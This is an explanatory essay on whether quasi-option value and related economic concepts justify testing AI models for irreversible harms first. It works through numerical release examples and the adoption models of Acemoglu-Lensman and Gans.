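# Option value and quasi-option value as reasons to test for irreversible AI harms first

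## The problem: limited testing effort and harms that cannot be undone

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to use later information in a decision because nobody has yet taken an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher introduced the term in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where they argued that a project that permanently destroys a natural area should have to meet a higher standard when people expect to learn more about the area's worth. Companies that build AI models face a partly similar choice. They test a model for dangerous abilities before release but cannot test for everything, and a few of the possible harms, such as an engineered epidemic, would be permanent. The open question is whether the 1974 result gives these companies a reason to test for the permanent harms first.

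### Why the tests need an order

In a pre-release test, the developer or an outside group evaluates a model for a dangerous capability or behaviour before the model becomes available. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the results help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. Governments also rely on such tests, at least in part, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts.

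Testers commonly check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out or assist a cyberattack, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control. Each of these four domains needs its own methods and specialists, but all four have to be tested in the same few days.

The time evaluators get depends on the release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators may get anything from no access before release to more than twenty business days, and that days are more usual than weeks. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix the ones that break. But longer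 access takes more time from the developer's staff, who have to supervise it, and can delay the release.

Dividing the testing days equally among the harms works poorly, because a test cut in half gives less than half the information. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which deals with models whose files anyone may download, distinguishes between basic and expert attackers. A tester can imitate a basic attacker with cleverly worded prompts, but an expert would retrain the model and build software around it. Imitating the expert takes far longer, and people in such a study need time to get up to speed. A study that stops too early may therefore make the model look safer than it is. Four shallow tests could all find nothing and leave the developer worse informed than one thorough test would have.

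Longer waiting periods would ease the limits on testing but not remove them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring a company from using a new model, even internally, for anything but safety tests until a fixed period has passed. The period would start at ten days. It might rise to ninety because more capable models have problems that rarely surface in short trials, such as those that appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together.

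Compute and money are also limited, though probably less so for the largest developers. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running one AI agent once through a set of software benchmarks at a few hundred dollars, and a team that repeats the run after every change will do so dozens of times. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) reports that in ordinary business use, testing can take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on running language models. These costs are a burden for small firms and academic groups. Leading laboratories can afford them, and are more constrained by time and by the number of people who know virology or network intrusion well enough to judge a model's output.

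Specialists do not move freely between domains. A virologist who is not asked to test for biological risk will not test for cyberattacks instead. OpenAI has started to build this into its arrangements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company expects several outside assessors to divide the work by expertise, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would begin. Dividing the work this way reduces competition between domains for people. It does less to reduce competition for testing days, access to the model, the developer's supervisors and the budget for hiring more specialists, so time spent on one domain still leaves less for the others.

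Because testing effort is limited, developers test for some harms before others, whether or not they write down an order. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the framework of one company that had chosen its domains by their potential impact and by how feasible they were to measure. The company had left out chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as AI that does AI research on its own. Developers could also consider whether a harm is irreversible. An irreversibility premium is the extra priority a harm receives because it cannot be undone, beyond the priority it receives for its probability and severity. Almost everyone agrees that more probable or more severe harms deserve more attention, so the question is whether irreversibility justifies any further priority.

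### Two things that may be irreversible

People usually judge a release by its expected net value, which is the benefits minus the harms, each weighted by its probability, and they treat the choice as now or never. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 units and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 50. The expected benefit is 9 and the expected harm is 5, so the expected net value is 4 and the release looks worthwhile. The net value would still be 4 whether the harm lasted a week or forever, unless the estimate of 50 already accounted for how long it would last.

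Something is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost. Some cases are borderline. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost–benefit analysis, mentions old forest that farmers clear for crops. A new forest may one day grow there and look much like the old one, but with a different ecology.

In AI, "irreversible" can describe a release or a harm, and often only one of the two is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is an irreversible release because the developer cannot call the files back once strangers have copied them. The harms that follow may still be reversible, such as petty fraud that banks refund. Releasing a chatbot that runs only on its maker's servers is reversible, since the company can switch it off within the hour. But if the chatbot had already helped a user with a pathogen and people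 had died, that harm would be irreversible.

Arrow and Fisher's argument is about an irreversible decision, but people who want to test for epidemics first are usually thinking of an irreversible harm.

### The valley and the motorway

Economists' work on this problem began with Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), who asked in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* whether to keep Hells Canyon on the Snake River for wilderness recreation or develop it further for hydroelectric power. They expected the benefits of a dam to shrink over its life, as newer power plants made electricity more cheaply, and the benefits of the wild canyon to grow with population, incomes and leisure. They showed that it can be right not to develop, even when current benefits favour it, if people would soon want to undo the development and could not. The planner in their model receives no new information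 and reaches this result by looking further ahead.

The next step was to allow for uncertainty about the canyon's value. According to *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015), the cost–benefit analysis still favoured the dam, and the prospect of losing the river for centuries seemed to make no difference to the result. The analysis appeared to omit some cost of acting irreversibly.

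In a simplified example, a government can dam a valley now or in ten years, but it cannot undo the dam. Researchers are still finding out what the valley's wildlife and scenery are worth. If the government waits and the valley turns out to be precious, it can keep the valley. If the valley turns out to be ordinary, the government can build the dam then, having lost ten years of cheap power. If it builds now, the research will come too late to use. Waiting lets the government act on what the researchers find, a benefit that a comparison of average values leaves out. The government should still build at once if the power it would lose by waiting is worth more than that benefit.

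This benefit exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and learning are all present. If the government already knew the valley's worth, it would learn nothing from research, and if it could take the dam down again, it could build now and correct the mistake later. The need for learning is the easiest to forget. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved, however large and permanent the loss might be. Anyone who appeals to quasi-option value in AI therefore has to say what information they expect and when it will come.

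Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result using the example of a planned motorway around Paris whose route would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace each unknown quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option more often than they should. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who consider only the average outcome, so the case for holding back does not depend on a preference for caution.

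### Three ideas called "option value"

The term "option value" was in use before 1974, and its several meanings still cause confusion. In *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, Weisbrod (1964) considered services that people use rarely and unpredictably, and that are costly or impossible to expand again after they have closed, such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit. Someone who may never visit a park might still pay a little to keep the option of visiting. The park collects none of that money through ticket sales, so it may deserve a public subsidy even if it loses money.

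Later economists tied Weisbrod's idea to risk aversion, a willingness to give up some average gain for certainty. The OECD chapter defines this option value as the most a person would pay in advance, before knowing whether they will want the service, minus the average benefit they can expect from it. This is a weak basis for a premium, because Bishop (1982) argued that the difference can be positive, zero or negative for a risk-averse person.

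Quasi-option value has a different source from option value. Graham-Tomasi (1993) compares the two in *Quasi-Option Value*, noting that Arrow and Fisher assumed a risk-neutral decision maker and derived the extra value from learning over time. Quasi-option value can never be negative, because a decision maker can ignore new information.

The third idea comes from the theory of business investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the fact that with most investments, a firm cannot get its money back but can usually wait for news about prices and costs before it spends. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this into a book in 1994. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net gain from being able to postpone an investment rather than having to decide now or never.

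Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the Dixit–Pindyck option value from quasi-option value, though the two are sometimes equal. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. It can be large even when waiting is a mistake, because delaying a very profitable project can lose more in profit than the learning is worth. The Dixit–Pindyck value already subtracts the loss from delay, so postponing is the better choice whenever it is positive. Traeger also identifies a simple option value, which is the gain from being able to act later instead of never when no new information will come. A laboratory that holds a model back for a month usually expects to release it afterwards, so a good part of what it keeps by waiting is simple option value, which doesn't depend on learning.

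### Where the information comes from

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the information is available before the decision is made. Getting information from a pre-release test takes effort, whereas the government in the valley example only had to wait while researchers worked.

In Graham-Tomasi's model, as in Arrow and Fisher's, information arrives whatever the decision maker does. This is independent learning. In AI, it would include learning about harm through time, research or laboratory tests, without a release. Dependent learning comes only from release or use. Costello and Kolstad's model includes some of each. Their mine owner discovers the environmental cost either by digging or at a fixed later date, whichever comes first. But digging empties the mine, so what the owner learns that way comes too late to be useful.

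A company can sometimes learn from deployment before it is too late to reverse course. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI, giving a firm three choices: deploy at once, wait, or pay a limited cost for a pilot. If the firm waits, it sees how far the technology advances but learns nothing about its own operations. A pilot teaches it about those operations, and it can still decide against adopting the technology. A staged release of an AI model to a small group of users is somewhat similar, provided the company can really end it and nothing irreversible happens among the first users.

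### Four answers

The first answer, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is that keeping a choice open has a value that averages leave out. Applied to AI, this would mean giving extra weight to harms that cannot be undone and testing for them earlier.

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. On this view, holding a model back can delay the information that the wait was meant to provide.

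Cost–benefit analysts give a third answer, that a correct measure of severity already accounts for irreversibility. It would measure the lifetime loss, meaning all the harm an event causes until the harm ends, after any feasible repair. Raising a harm's priority again because it is irreversible would then be double counting. The OECD chapter makes a related point about nature, saying that quasi-option value is not a further component of an asset's total economic value but a reminder to decide rationally.

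The last answer concerns ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to people's preference for known odds over unknown ones, and in 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized it as a rule for judging each choice by its worst plausible probability. This preference can explain an urge to test first for an engineered epidemic without any appeal to irreversibility, because nobody knows how likely the epidemic is. On this account, people should feel the same urge about a fully repairable harm if its odds were just as unclear.

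## First view: keeping the choice open has a value of its own

The argument for an irreversibility premium comes from a decision that someone can make now or later. Arrow and Fisher worked through it for wild land, and Henry for the forests in the path of the Paris motorway. The arithmetic is simple, but it matters because the premium is large in some cases and too small to change the decision in others.

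### Two periods and a step nobody can take back

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the 1974 model in plainer notation. A planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop now, and decides again in a later period. Land developed now stays developed. The planner knows what development is worth today but not what it will be worth later, because the wild land may turn out to contain something valuable, such as a plant with medical uses. Benefits grow in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. The planner wants the largest total benefit on average, and the question is whether the best choice now changes because the later value will be known before the second period begins.

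An AI developer's decision can take the same form. Suppose a developer has finished a model and can publish its weights now, next period or never. Once the weights are out, nobody can recall them. The model brings benefits worth 1 in each period it is available. There is a 6% chance that it is harmful, and a harmful model also does damage worth 10 in each period. A gain next period counts as much as a gain now. By the start of the second period, researchers will know whether the model is harmful, even if the developer has not published it.

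If the developer publishes now, the average damage in each period is 6% of 10, or 0.60. The net gain is 0.40 a period, or 0.80 over the two periods. The expected net value is positive, so release passes the ordinary test.

If the developer waits, it earns nothing in the first period. In the second, there is a 94% chance that the researchers have found the model harmless, in which case the developer publishes it and gains 1. If they have found it harmful, the developer withholds it and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.94 on average, which is 0.14 more than publishing now, even though publishing now would also be worthwhile.

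The 0.14 is the 0.54 the developer saves by waiting, less the first period's net gain of 0.40, which it gives up. The saving comes from not releasing a harmful model in the second period. That release would have caused a net loss of 9 (damage of 10 less the benefit of 1), and 6% of 9 is 0.54.

All of this depends on the release being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw the model, it would publish at once, earn 0.40 in the first period, and then keep the model available only if the researchers cleared it, for another 0.94. The total would be 1.34. If it can't withdraw the model, the best it can do is wait, for 0.94, so irreversibility lowers its total by 0.40.

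### Why averages err in one direction

Henry's proof was about planners who replace each unknown quantity with its average. In the release example, such a planner assumes the model does damage of 0.60 in every period for certain. A model like that is always worth releasing, so there is nothing to find out, and waiting only loses one period of gains. But the real model is worth either plus 1 or minus 9 in each period, and the developer would want to release it only in the first case.

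The general proof compares a planner who has learned the truth with one who has not. The informed planner picks the better action in each possible situation. The uninformed planner must pick one action for all situations, and the best choice is the one with the higher average outcome. The informed planner does at least as well in every situation, and so at least as well on average. In symbols, E[max] ≥ max E, where E is the average over situations and max takes the higher value of the two actions. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the truth turns out to be. Learning the truth is then worth nothing, because it would not change what anyone does.

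Averaging undervalues waiting, because waiting leaves a later choice that learning can improve. It gives the right value for acting, since a planner who has already acted has no second choice to make. Averaging therefore leads planners to take irreversible steps more often than is best. Fisher and Hanemann prove that a planner who expects to learn never develops more in the first period than one who does not.

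This argument does not require the planner to dislike risk or expect bad news. Graham-Tomasi points out that the prospect of better research on tropical forests is a reason to conserve more of them, even though the research might find them less valuable than people now believe. In the release example, waiting for the researchers' report is the better choice even though they will most likely clear the model.

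Economists had long made the mistake of replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that this may seem irrational and that generations of cost–benefit analysts, Fisher included, had done it anyway.

Fisher and Hanemann use a partly invented example about corn to show how large the correction can be. In the 1970s, botanists searching a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, guessed that a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and ploughing. Fisher and Hanemann imagine deciding whether to develop the area before anyone had found the plant. They give preservation a 25% chance of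 producing any benefit, up to $6.8 billion, and development a 90% chance of producing some benefit, up to $7 billion. On average, the future benefits are $3.1 billion for development and less than $0.8 billion for preservation.

In some of the possible futures the plant is worth more than the development, and a planner who has kept the land can respond to that. Fisher and Hanemann put the value of being able to respond at $328 million. An analyst who used the averages would miss this value and see no reason to hesitate. Development should go ahead only if its benefits in the first period exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. This amount is about a tenth of the later benefits expected from development, so counting it would stop a project with small immediate benefits but not one with large ones.

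### Three values of holding back

Traeger divides the gain from holding back into parts. Write V(1) for the value of acting in the first period. It is a single number, since there is nothing left to decide afterwards. Write V(0) for the value of not acting in the first period. This depends on what the planner can do next, and Traeger distinguishes three cases by a small letter:

- Vⁿ(0) is the value when the planner never acts. In the release example this is 0.
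- Vᵖ(0) is the value when the planner can postpone the decision but will learn nothing. The developer would publish in the second period for a net gain of 0.40.
- Vˡ(0) is the value when the planner can postpone and will learn. This is the 0.94.

Quasi-option value is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), which is 0.54 here. Simple option value is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is 0.40. Expected net value compares acting now with never acting, V(1) − Vⁿ(0), and comes to 0.80. Traeger proves that acting now is the better choice if, and only if,

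expected net value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

In the release example 0.80 is less than 0.94, so the developer should wait.

Leaving out the simple option value can lead to the wrong answer. A developer might compare the expected net value of publishing, 0.80, with the quasi-option value alone, 0.54, and publish. But the 0.80 measures publishing against never publishing, and a developer who waits gives up only one period of the model's benefits. The simple option value corrects for this by adding back what the developer could still gain by publishing later without any news. Under Traeger's rule, if the quasi-option value alone exceeds the expected net value, waiting is right and there is no need to calculate the simple option value.

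Traeger's numerical example shows how much the answer can depend on patience. An irreversible project costs 1 now and later pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its expected net value is 1. Postponing it by a period multiplies its costs and benefits by a discount factor, which is below 1 because people value later gains less. The postponed project is worth 1 times this factor without learning and 1.5 times the factor with learning, so postponing is better only if the factor is above two thirds. In the release example the threshold is about 0.74, so a developer who valued the second period at less than 74% of the first should publish at once.

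### The Dixit–Pindyck value

The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from being allowed to postpone a choice. It equals the best result available when postponing and learning are possible, minus the best result when the choice is now or never. In the release example, these are 0.94 and 0.80, so the value is 0.14.

In the 1997 working paper that a journal published in 2000, Fisher tried to show that this value and quasi-option value were the same. If they were, environmental economists could borrow results from the much larger literature on investment and financial options. Fisher argued that the ability to postpone and the information gained by waiting each have value only because of the other. The formal proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the terms they share. That works when waiting is the best choice in both, but in the release example a developer who expects no news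 would publish at once, so the terms do not cancel.

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaws. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the value of postponing apart from any information. In Traeger's terms, the second part is simple option value minus expected net value. Here it is 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40, because a developer who postpones without learning anything only loses a period of gains. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 0.54 gives the Dixit–Pindyck value of 0.14. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases.

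The same 2015 paper calculates both values for an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year its price will be permanently 100 or 300, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, and committing today to build next year is worth 545. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600, or 173, while quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or about 227. A firm that treated 227 as its gain from waiting would overstate that gain by almost a third.

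The difference also affects how much a developer should be willing to spend on finding out. Fisher and Hanemann call quasi-option value a conditional value of information because it assumes the developer has already decided to hold back. The ordinary value of information is never higher and is often lower. In the release example, the developer should pay at most 0.14 for the researchers' answer, not 0.54, because without the answer it would have published and earned 0.80.

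The 2015 paper concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value gives the most direct decision rule, but thinks quasi-option value better shows what is at stake in the trade-off. The Dixit–Pindyck value is enough for deciding whether to hold back a release, but Traeger's division is more useful for deciding which information to look for, because it shows how much of the gain comes from information and how much from delay.

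### The probability at which the answer changes

The 6% was an arbitrary choice, so this calculation finds the probability at which the decision changes. Let p be the probability that the model is harmful. Publishing now is worth 1 − 10p in each period, or 2 − 20p in all, and waiting is worth 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 1/19, or about 5.3%. A developer who used averages would publish at any probability below 10%, where 2 − 20p reaches zero. Between 5.3% and 10%, the developer should wait even though publishing now has positive expected net value.

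| Probability that the model is harmful | 2% | 6% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1.60 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Wait, learn nothing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wait and learn | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Simple option value | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dixit–Pindyck value | 0 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Best choice | Publish now | Wait | Wait |

At 12%, the quasi-option value equals the Dixit–Pindyck value, because a developer who expected no news would not publish in either period. The prospect of learning then makes release more likely. A developer who decided by averages would never publish the model, while one who waited for the researchers would publish it 88% of the time.

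The switching point also depends on how severe the damage is. Suppose a harmful model did damage of 1,000 a period instead of 10. A developer going by averages should then publish only if the probability of harm is below 0.1%, and allowing for learning lowers that limit to about 0.05%. Most of the caution comes from the size of the harm. Making the damage a hundred times worse cut the tolerable probability by a factor of about a hundred, whereas the premium for irreversibility can never do much more than halve it in this two-period example.

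The premium grows when the information comes quickly. In the example, the researchers take half of the model's useful life to reach an answer. If a model would be in use for a year and the answer took a month, waiting would give up one month of benefits and protect the other eleven. With damage of 10 again, the switching point would fall from 5.3% to about 0.9%. If the answer took nine months, it would rise to about 7.7%, close to the 10% that averages give. As a rough rule, when the damage is large, the premium multiplies the tolerable probability by the share of the model's useful life that the research takes. The premium would therefore justify a lot of caution if days of research could settle whether a model is harmful, but very little if the research might take as long as the model is in use.

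### How people respond, and how large the premium is

Henry's result is about what a planner should do. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested whether people do it. They had students make a first choice, presented as a portfolio decision, that determined how much freedom the students would have in a later choice, presented as an investment. The experimenters varied how much information the students could expect before the later choice. If Henry was right, students who expected more information should have taken less irreversible positions at the start. They did, and Rauchs and Willinger regard the prediction as strongly supported.

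In a companion paper, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) looked for the same effect without assuming that subjects maximise expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. They found it again, and suggest that it is compatible with people not following the theory. So people do not seem to need much sophistication to prefer staying flexible when news is coming. The experiments are weaker evidence about how companies behave, because the students were told to expect information, whereas a developer has to judge whether any is coming.

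Estimates of the premium's size differ widely. The OECD chapter on quasi-option value describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as whether to count the forests' benefits to other countries and how fast their value will rise as forest becomes scarcer.

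By contrast, a survey about Clear Lake in Iowa found that people attached a high cost to committing early, more than 75% of what they would pay on average. Researchers had asked residents what they would pay for cleaner water now, when they could instead wait a year and learn more about what the improvement was worth to them. The survey is thin evidence for a general figure, because it had only 158 respondents and measured what people say they would pay. An irreversible step and an uncertain future don't by themselves make the premium large, so it has to be worked out for each case.

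### A model of AI adoption

The most developed application of this reasoning to AI is an economic model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023). *Regulating Transformative Technologies* asks how fast a society should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In the model, each sector of the economy, such as education or the media, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. Society may later discover that the new technology has widespread harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If that happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove language models from teaching even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

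Nobody in the model knows at first whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one lowers the planner's estimate of the probability that one ever will. The planner is risk-neutral, as in the 1974 papers, and should adopt the technology in a sector once the extra output today exceeds the expected lasting loss. This expected loss is the product of the current probability that a disaster is coming, the rate at which disasters arrive, the chance that the sector will be stuck, and the total loss if it is.

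Adoption starts slowly because a sector that delays can still adopt the technology later. It gives up some output in the meantime but avoids being locked in if the technology proves harmful. Sectors with the least potential damage should adopt first, and more dangerous ones should follow as the fear of harm declines. Acemoglu and Lensman show that under reasonable conditions the adoption path is convex, with few sectors adopting at first and many adopting once society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

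To illustrate this, they set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser harms. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that use the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, and if it grows at 3.8%, almost 60.

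A better technology can spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology is more dangerous to be stuck with. Second, when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, a short delay loses little, while a lasting loss becomes enormous. Acemoglu and Lensman discount at 4% a year. With growth of 2.6%, a sector that is stuck loses about 70 times its current yearly net damage over all future years; with growth of 3.8%, it loses 500 times. With growth of 4%, the total would be infinite. The 60-year figure therefore depends a good deal on a growth rate very close to the discount rate, and should not be read as a forecast. The slower spread also depends on the assumption that, after a disaster, the damage exceeds what the technology produces in every sector. Without that assumption, faster growth can speed up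 adoption.

A new technology would also spread sooner if it were much better than the old one from the beginning. In the illustration, the two are equally good in the first year, so switching at once would bring risk and no gain. With growth of 2.6%, every sector stays on the old technology for about 18 years under the adoption rule.

Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, and it should be higher for sectors that are more likely to be unable to stop using the technology. Where governments cannot set separate taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman show that it can help to bar the most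 dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

The model's weak point is its assumption about learning. The chance of a disaster in any year does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so the planner learns just as fast when nobody uses it as when everybody does. In the case with 2.6% growth, the planner's estimate of the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 9% during the 18 years before any sector adopts the technology. Fisher and Hanemann made the same assumption about wild land, where it is reasonable because people learn about a plant's medical uses by studying the plant, and destroying its habitat would teach them nothing. The assumption is harder to defend for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made it mostly for simplicity, though they think people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. They add that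 early adoption might increase the risks or help society learn, and they leave this to later research. If most harms are discovered only through use, a long wait with no users would provide little information, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

### When an irreversible release is still right

Even where learning does not depend on release, the 1974 argument supports restricting irreversible steps, not forbidding them. Arrow and Fisher treated uncertainty about environmental costs as lowering the net benefits of an activity, and they therefore recommended "some restriction of the activity".

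The release example shows that an irreversible step can be the better choice. If the model has only a 2% chance of being harmful, quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.18, because the researchers might find something that would stop the release. But waiting for them means losing a period of benefits worth 0.80. Publishing now is worth 1.60 and waiting 0.98, so the developer should publish, even though nobody could ever withdraw the model and the researchers would have known for certain one period later whether it was harmful.

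## Second view: release is how harms are discovered

Waiting was the better choice in the release example because the researchers would finish their work within one period, whether or not the model was public. But a developer who learns nothing while holding a model back loses a period of benefits and then faces the same decision, with the same 6% chance of harm. Some AI developers think this case is more realistic. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects serious problems with cybersecurity and biology but believes that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

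### The objection of 1984

Economists had made the same point about wild land forty years earlier. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, independently observed that the information may come from developing the land. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil beneath a wilderness. Nobody can learn much about the amount of oil without developing some of the land, and Graham-Tomasi accepts that this undermines the usual results about quasi-option value.

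Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, conceded that people have a stronger reason to develop some of the land if they can get the information only by developing. They argued that how much this matters in practice depends on two empirical questions: whether development really is the only source of the information, and how much development it takes to get it.

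They contrasted oil with plants to show that the first fact varies. Off the coast of California, companies may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the rock holds enough oil to sell, but that uncertainty is about the gains from development. In most cases where economists had used quasi-option value, the uncertainty was about the environmental costs, and scientists can usually resolve it with research, for example by testing native plants for medical uses. Somebody has to commission and pay for this research, but it still counts as independent learning because it could go ahead even if nobody built anything.

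AI harms fall on both sides of this line. Virologists can study in a laboratory whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. The effect of chatbots on how much pupils learn over several years is more like the oil, since researchers can't observe it until some schools use chatbots. Graham-Tomasi also mentions the possibility that people sometimes learn more by holding back. Schools may be an example of this too, because pupils without chatbots are the comparison group, and researchers lose that group once every school adopts chatbots.

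Freeman had assumed that any development at all reveals all the information, and that none is revealed without it. Fisher and Hanemann called the relationship between the amount of development and the information gained the "information production function", and thought that the right policy depends on how quickly its returns diminish.

In the release example, suppose the developer can publish the model to any fraction of its eventual users but cannot take it back from those who have it. If Freeman's assumption holds, a single user is enough to reveal whether the model is harmful, so the developer should publish to one user and then decide about everybody else. This plan is worth almost exactly 0.94, the same as waiting for the researchers. If it took 10% of the users to reveal whether the model is harmful, publishing to them first would be worth about 0.93. Publishing to everyone at once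 is worth 0.80, so dependent learning does not by itself favour a large release.

### Gans's model of AI adoption

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) applies the 1984 objection to AI. It is largely a reply to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assumed that time alone reveals the danger. Gans calls this assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing.

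A planner chooses the scale of adoption in each of two periods, from 0 (nobody uses the technology) to 1 (everybody does). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period. The technology is harmful with probability μ, and if so each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. A harmful technology reveals itself during the first period with a probability equal to the scale of adoption, x. A harmless one never raises an alarm. So an alarm is conclusive, and a quiet period is mildly good news, after which the planner lowers the probability of harm to

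μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

In the release example, b is 1, d is 10 and μ is 6%. After a quiet period at half scale, the developer should put the probability that the model is harmful at about 3%. A quiet period at full scale lowers the probability to zero, and a period without any release leaves it at 6%.

The developer should release the model to everyone immediately if it can withdraw it later. That is worth 1.34, the same as in the first view, because a full release reveals the truth as surely as the researchers did. Waiting is worth only 0.40, because the developer learns nothing and then releases the model in the second period anyway.

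A reversible release can make sense even when the developer expects to lose by it at first. If the chance of harm were 12%, the first period would bring an average loss of 0.20, and a developer who could not learn from it would never release the model. But a developer who can learn finds out in the first period whether the model is safe, which makes the second period worth 0.88 on average. The release is therefore worth 0.68 overall, and it stays worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 18%.

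If the developer cannot withdraw the model, the value of a first release at scale x is

0.40(1 + x) + 0.54x(1 − x).

The first term is the average gain from releasing at scale x now and to everybody later, without learning anything. The second is the gain from learning, where 0.54 is the loss the developer avoids by keeping a harmful model out of the second period. It avoids that loss only if the harm appears, which has probability x, and only for the share of users who do not have the model yet, which is 1 − x. The gain from learning is therefore zero at full scale, because every user already has the model, and at zero scale, because the developer learns nothing.

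The learning term is largest at half scale, and the first term favours a larger release. The best first step is about 87%, and it is worth 0.81. In general, with δ for the weight on the second period (1 in the example), the best scale is

x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)] / [2δμ(d − b)],

or 1 if this comes out above 1. The January 2024 draft prints b(1 − δμ) in the numerator where δμ(d − b) belongs. The printed version gives 1.24 for the release example, which would mean full release, although the draft's own threshold calls for a partial one whenever the chance of harm is above 5.3%. The corrected formula agrees with that threshold.

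The 5.3% is also the probability at which the developer in the first view switched from publishing to waiting. The two match because any harm is almost certain to show when nearly everyone has the model, so holding back the last few users is like waiting for researchers who are sure to find the answer.

Releasing the model to 87% of users is the best scale, but it gains the developer only about 0.01 over publishing to everyone, which is worth 0.80. With researchers at work, withholding it from everyone gained 0.14. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot limit them to 87% of users, because anyone who has the files can copy them. The choice is then between publishing, worth 0.80, and waiting, worth 0.40. When the release is irreversible, whether publishing or waiting is better depends on where the information comes from.

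| | Developer can withdraw the model | Developer cannot withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn the truth anyway | Publish to all: 1.34. Wait: 0.94 | Publish to all: 0.80. Wait: 0.94 |
| Only release reveals the truth | Publish to all: 1.34. Wait: 0.40 | Publish to 87%: 0.81. Publish to all: 0.80. Wait: 0.40 |

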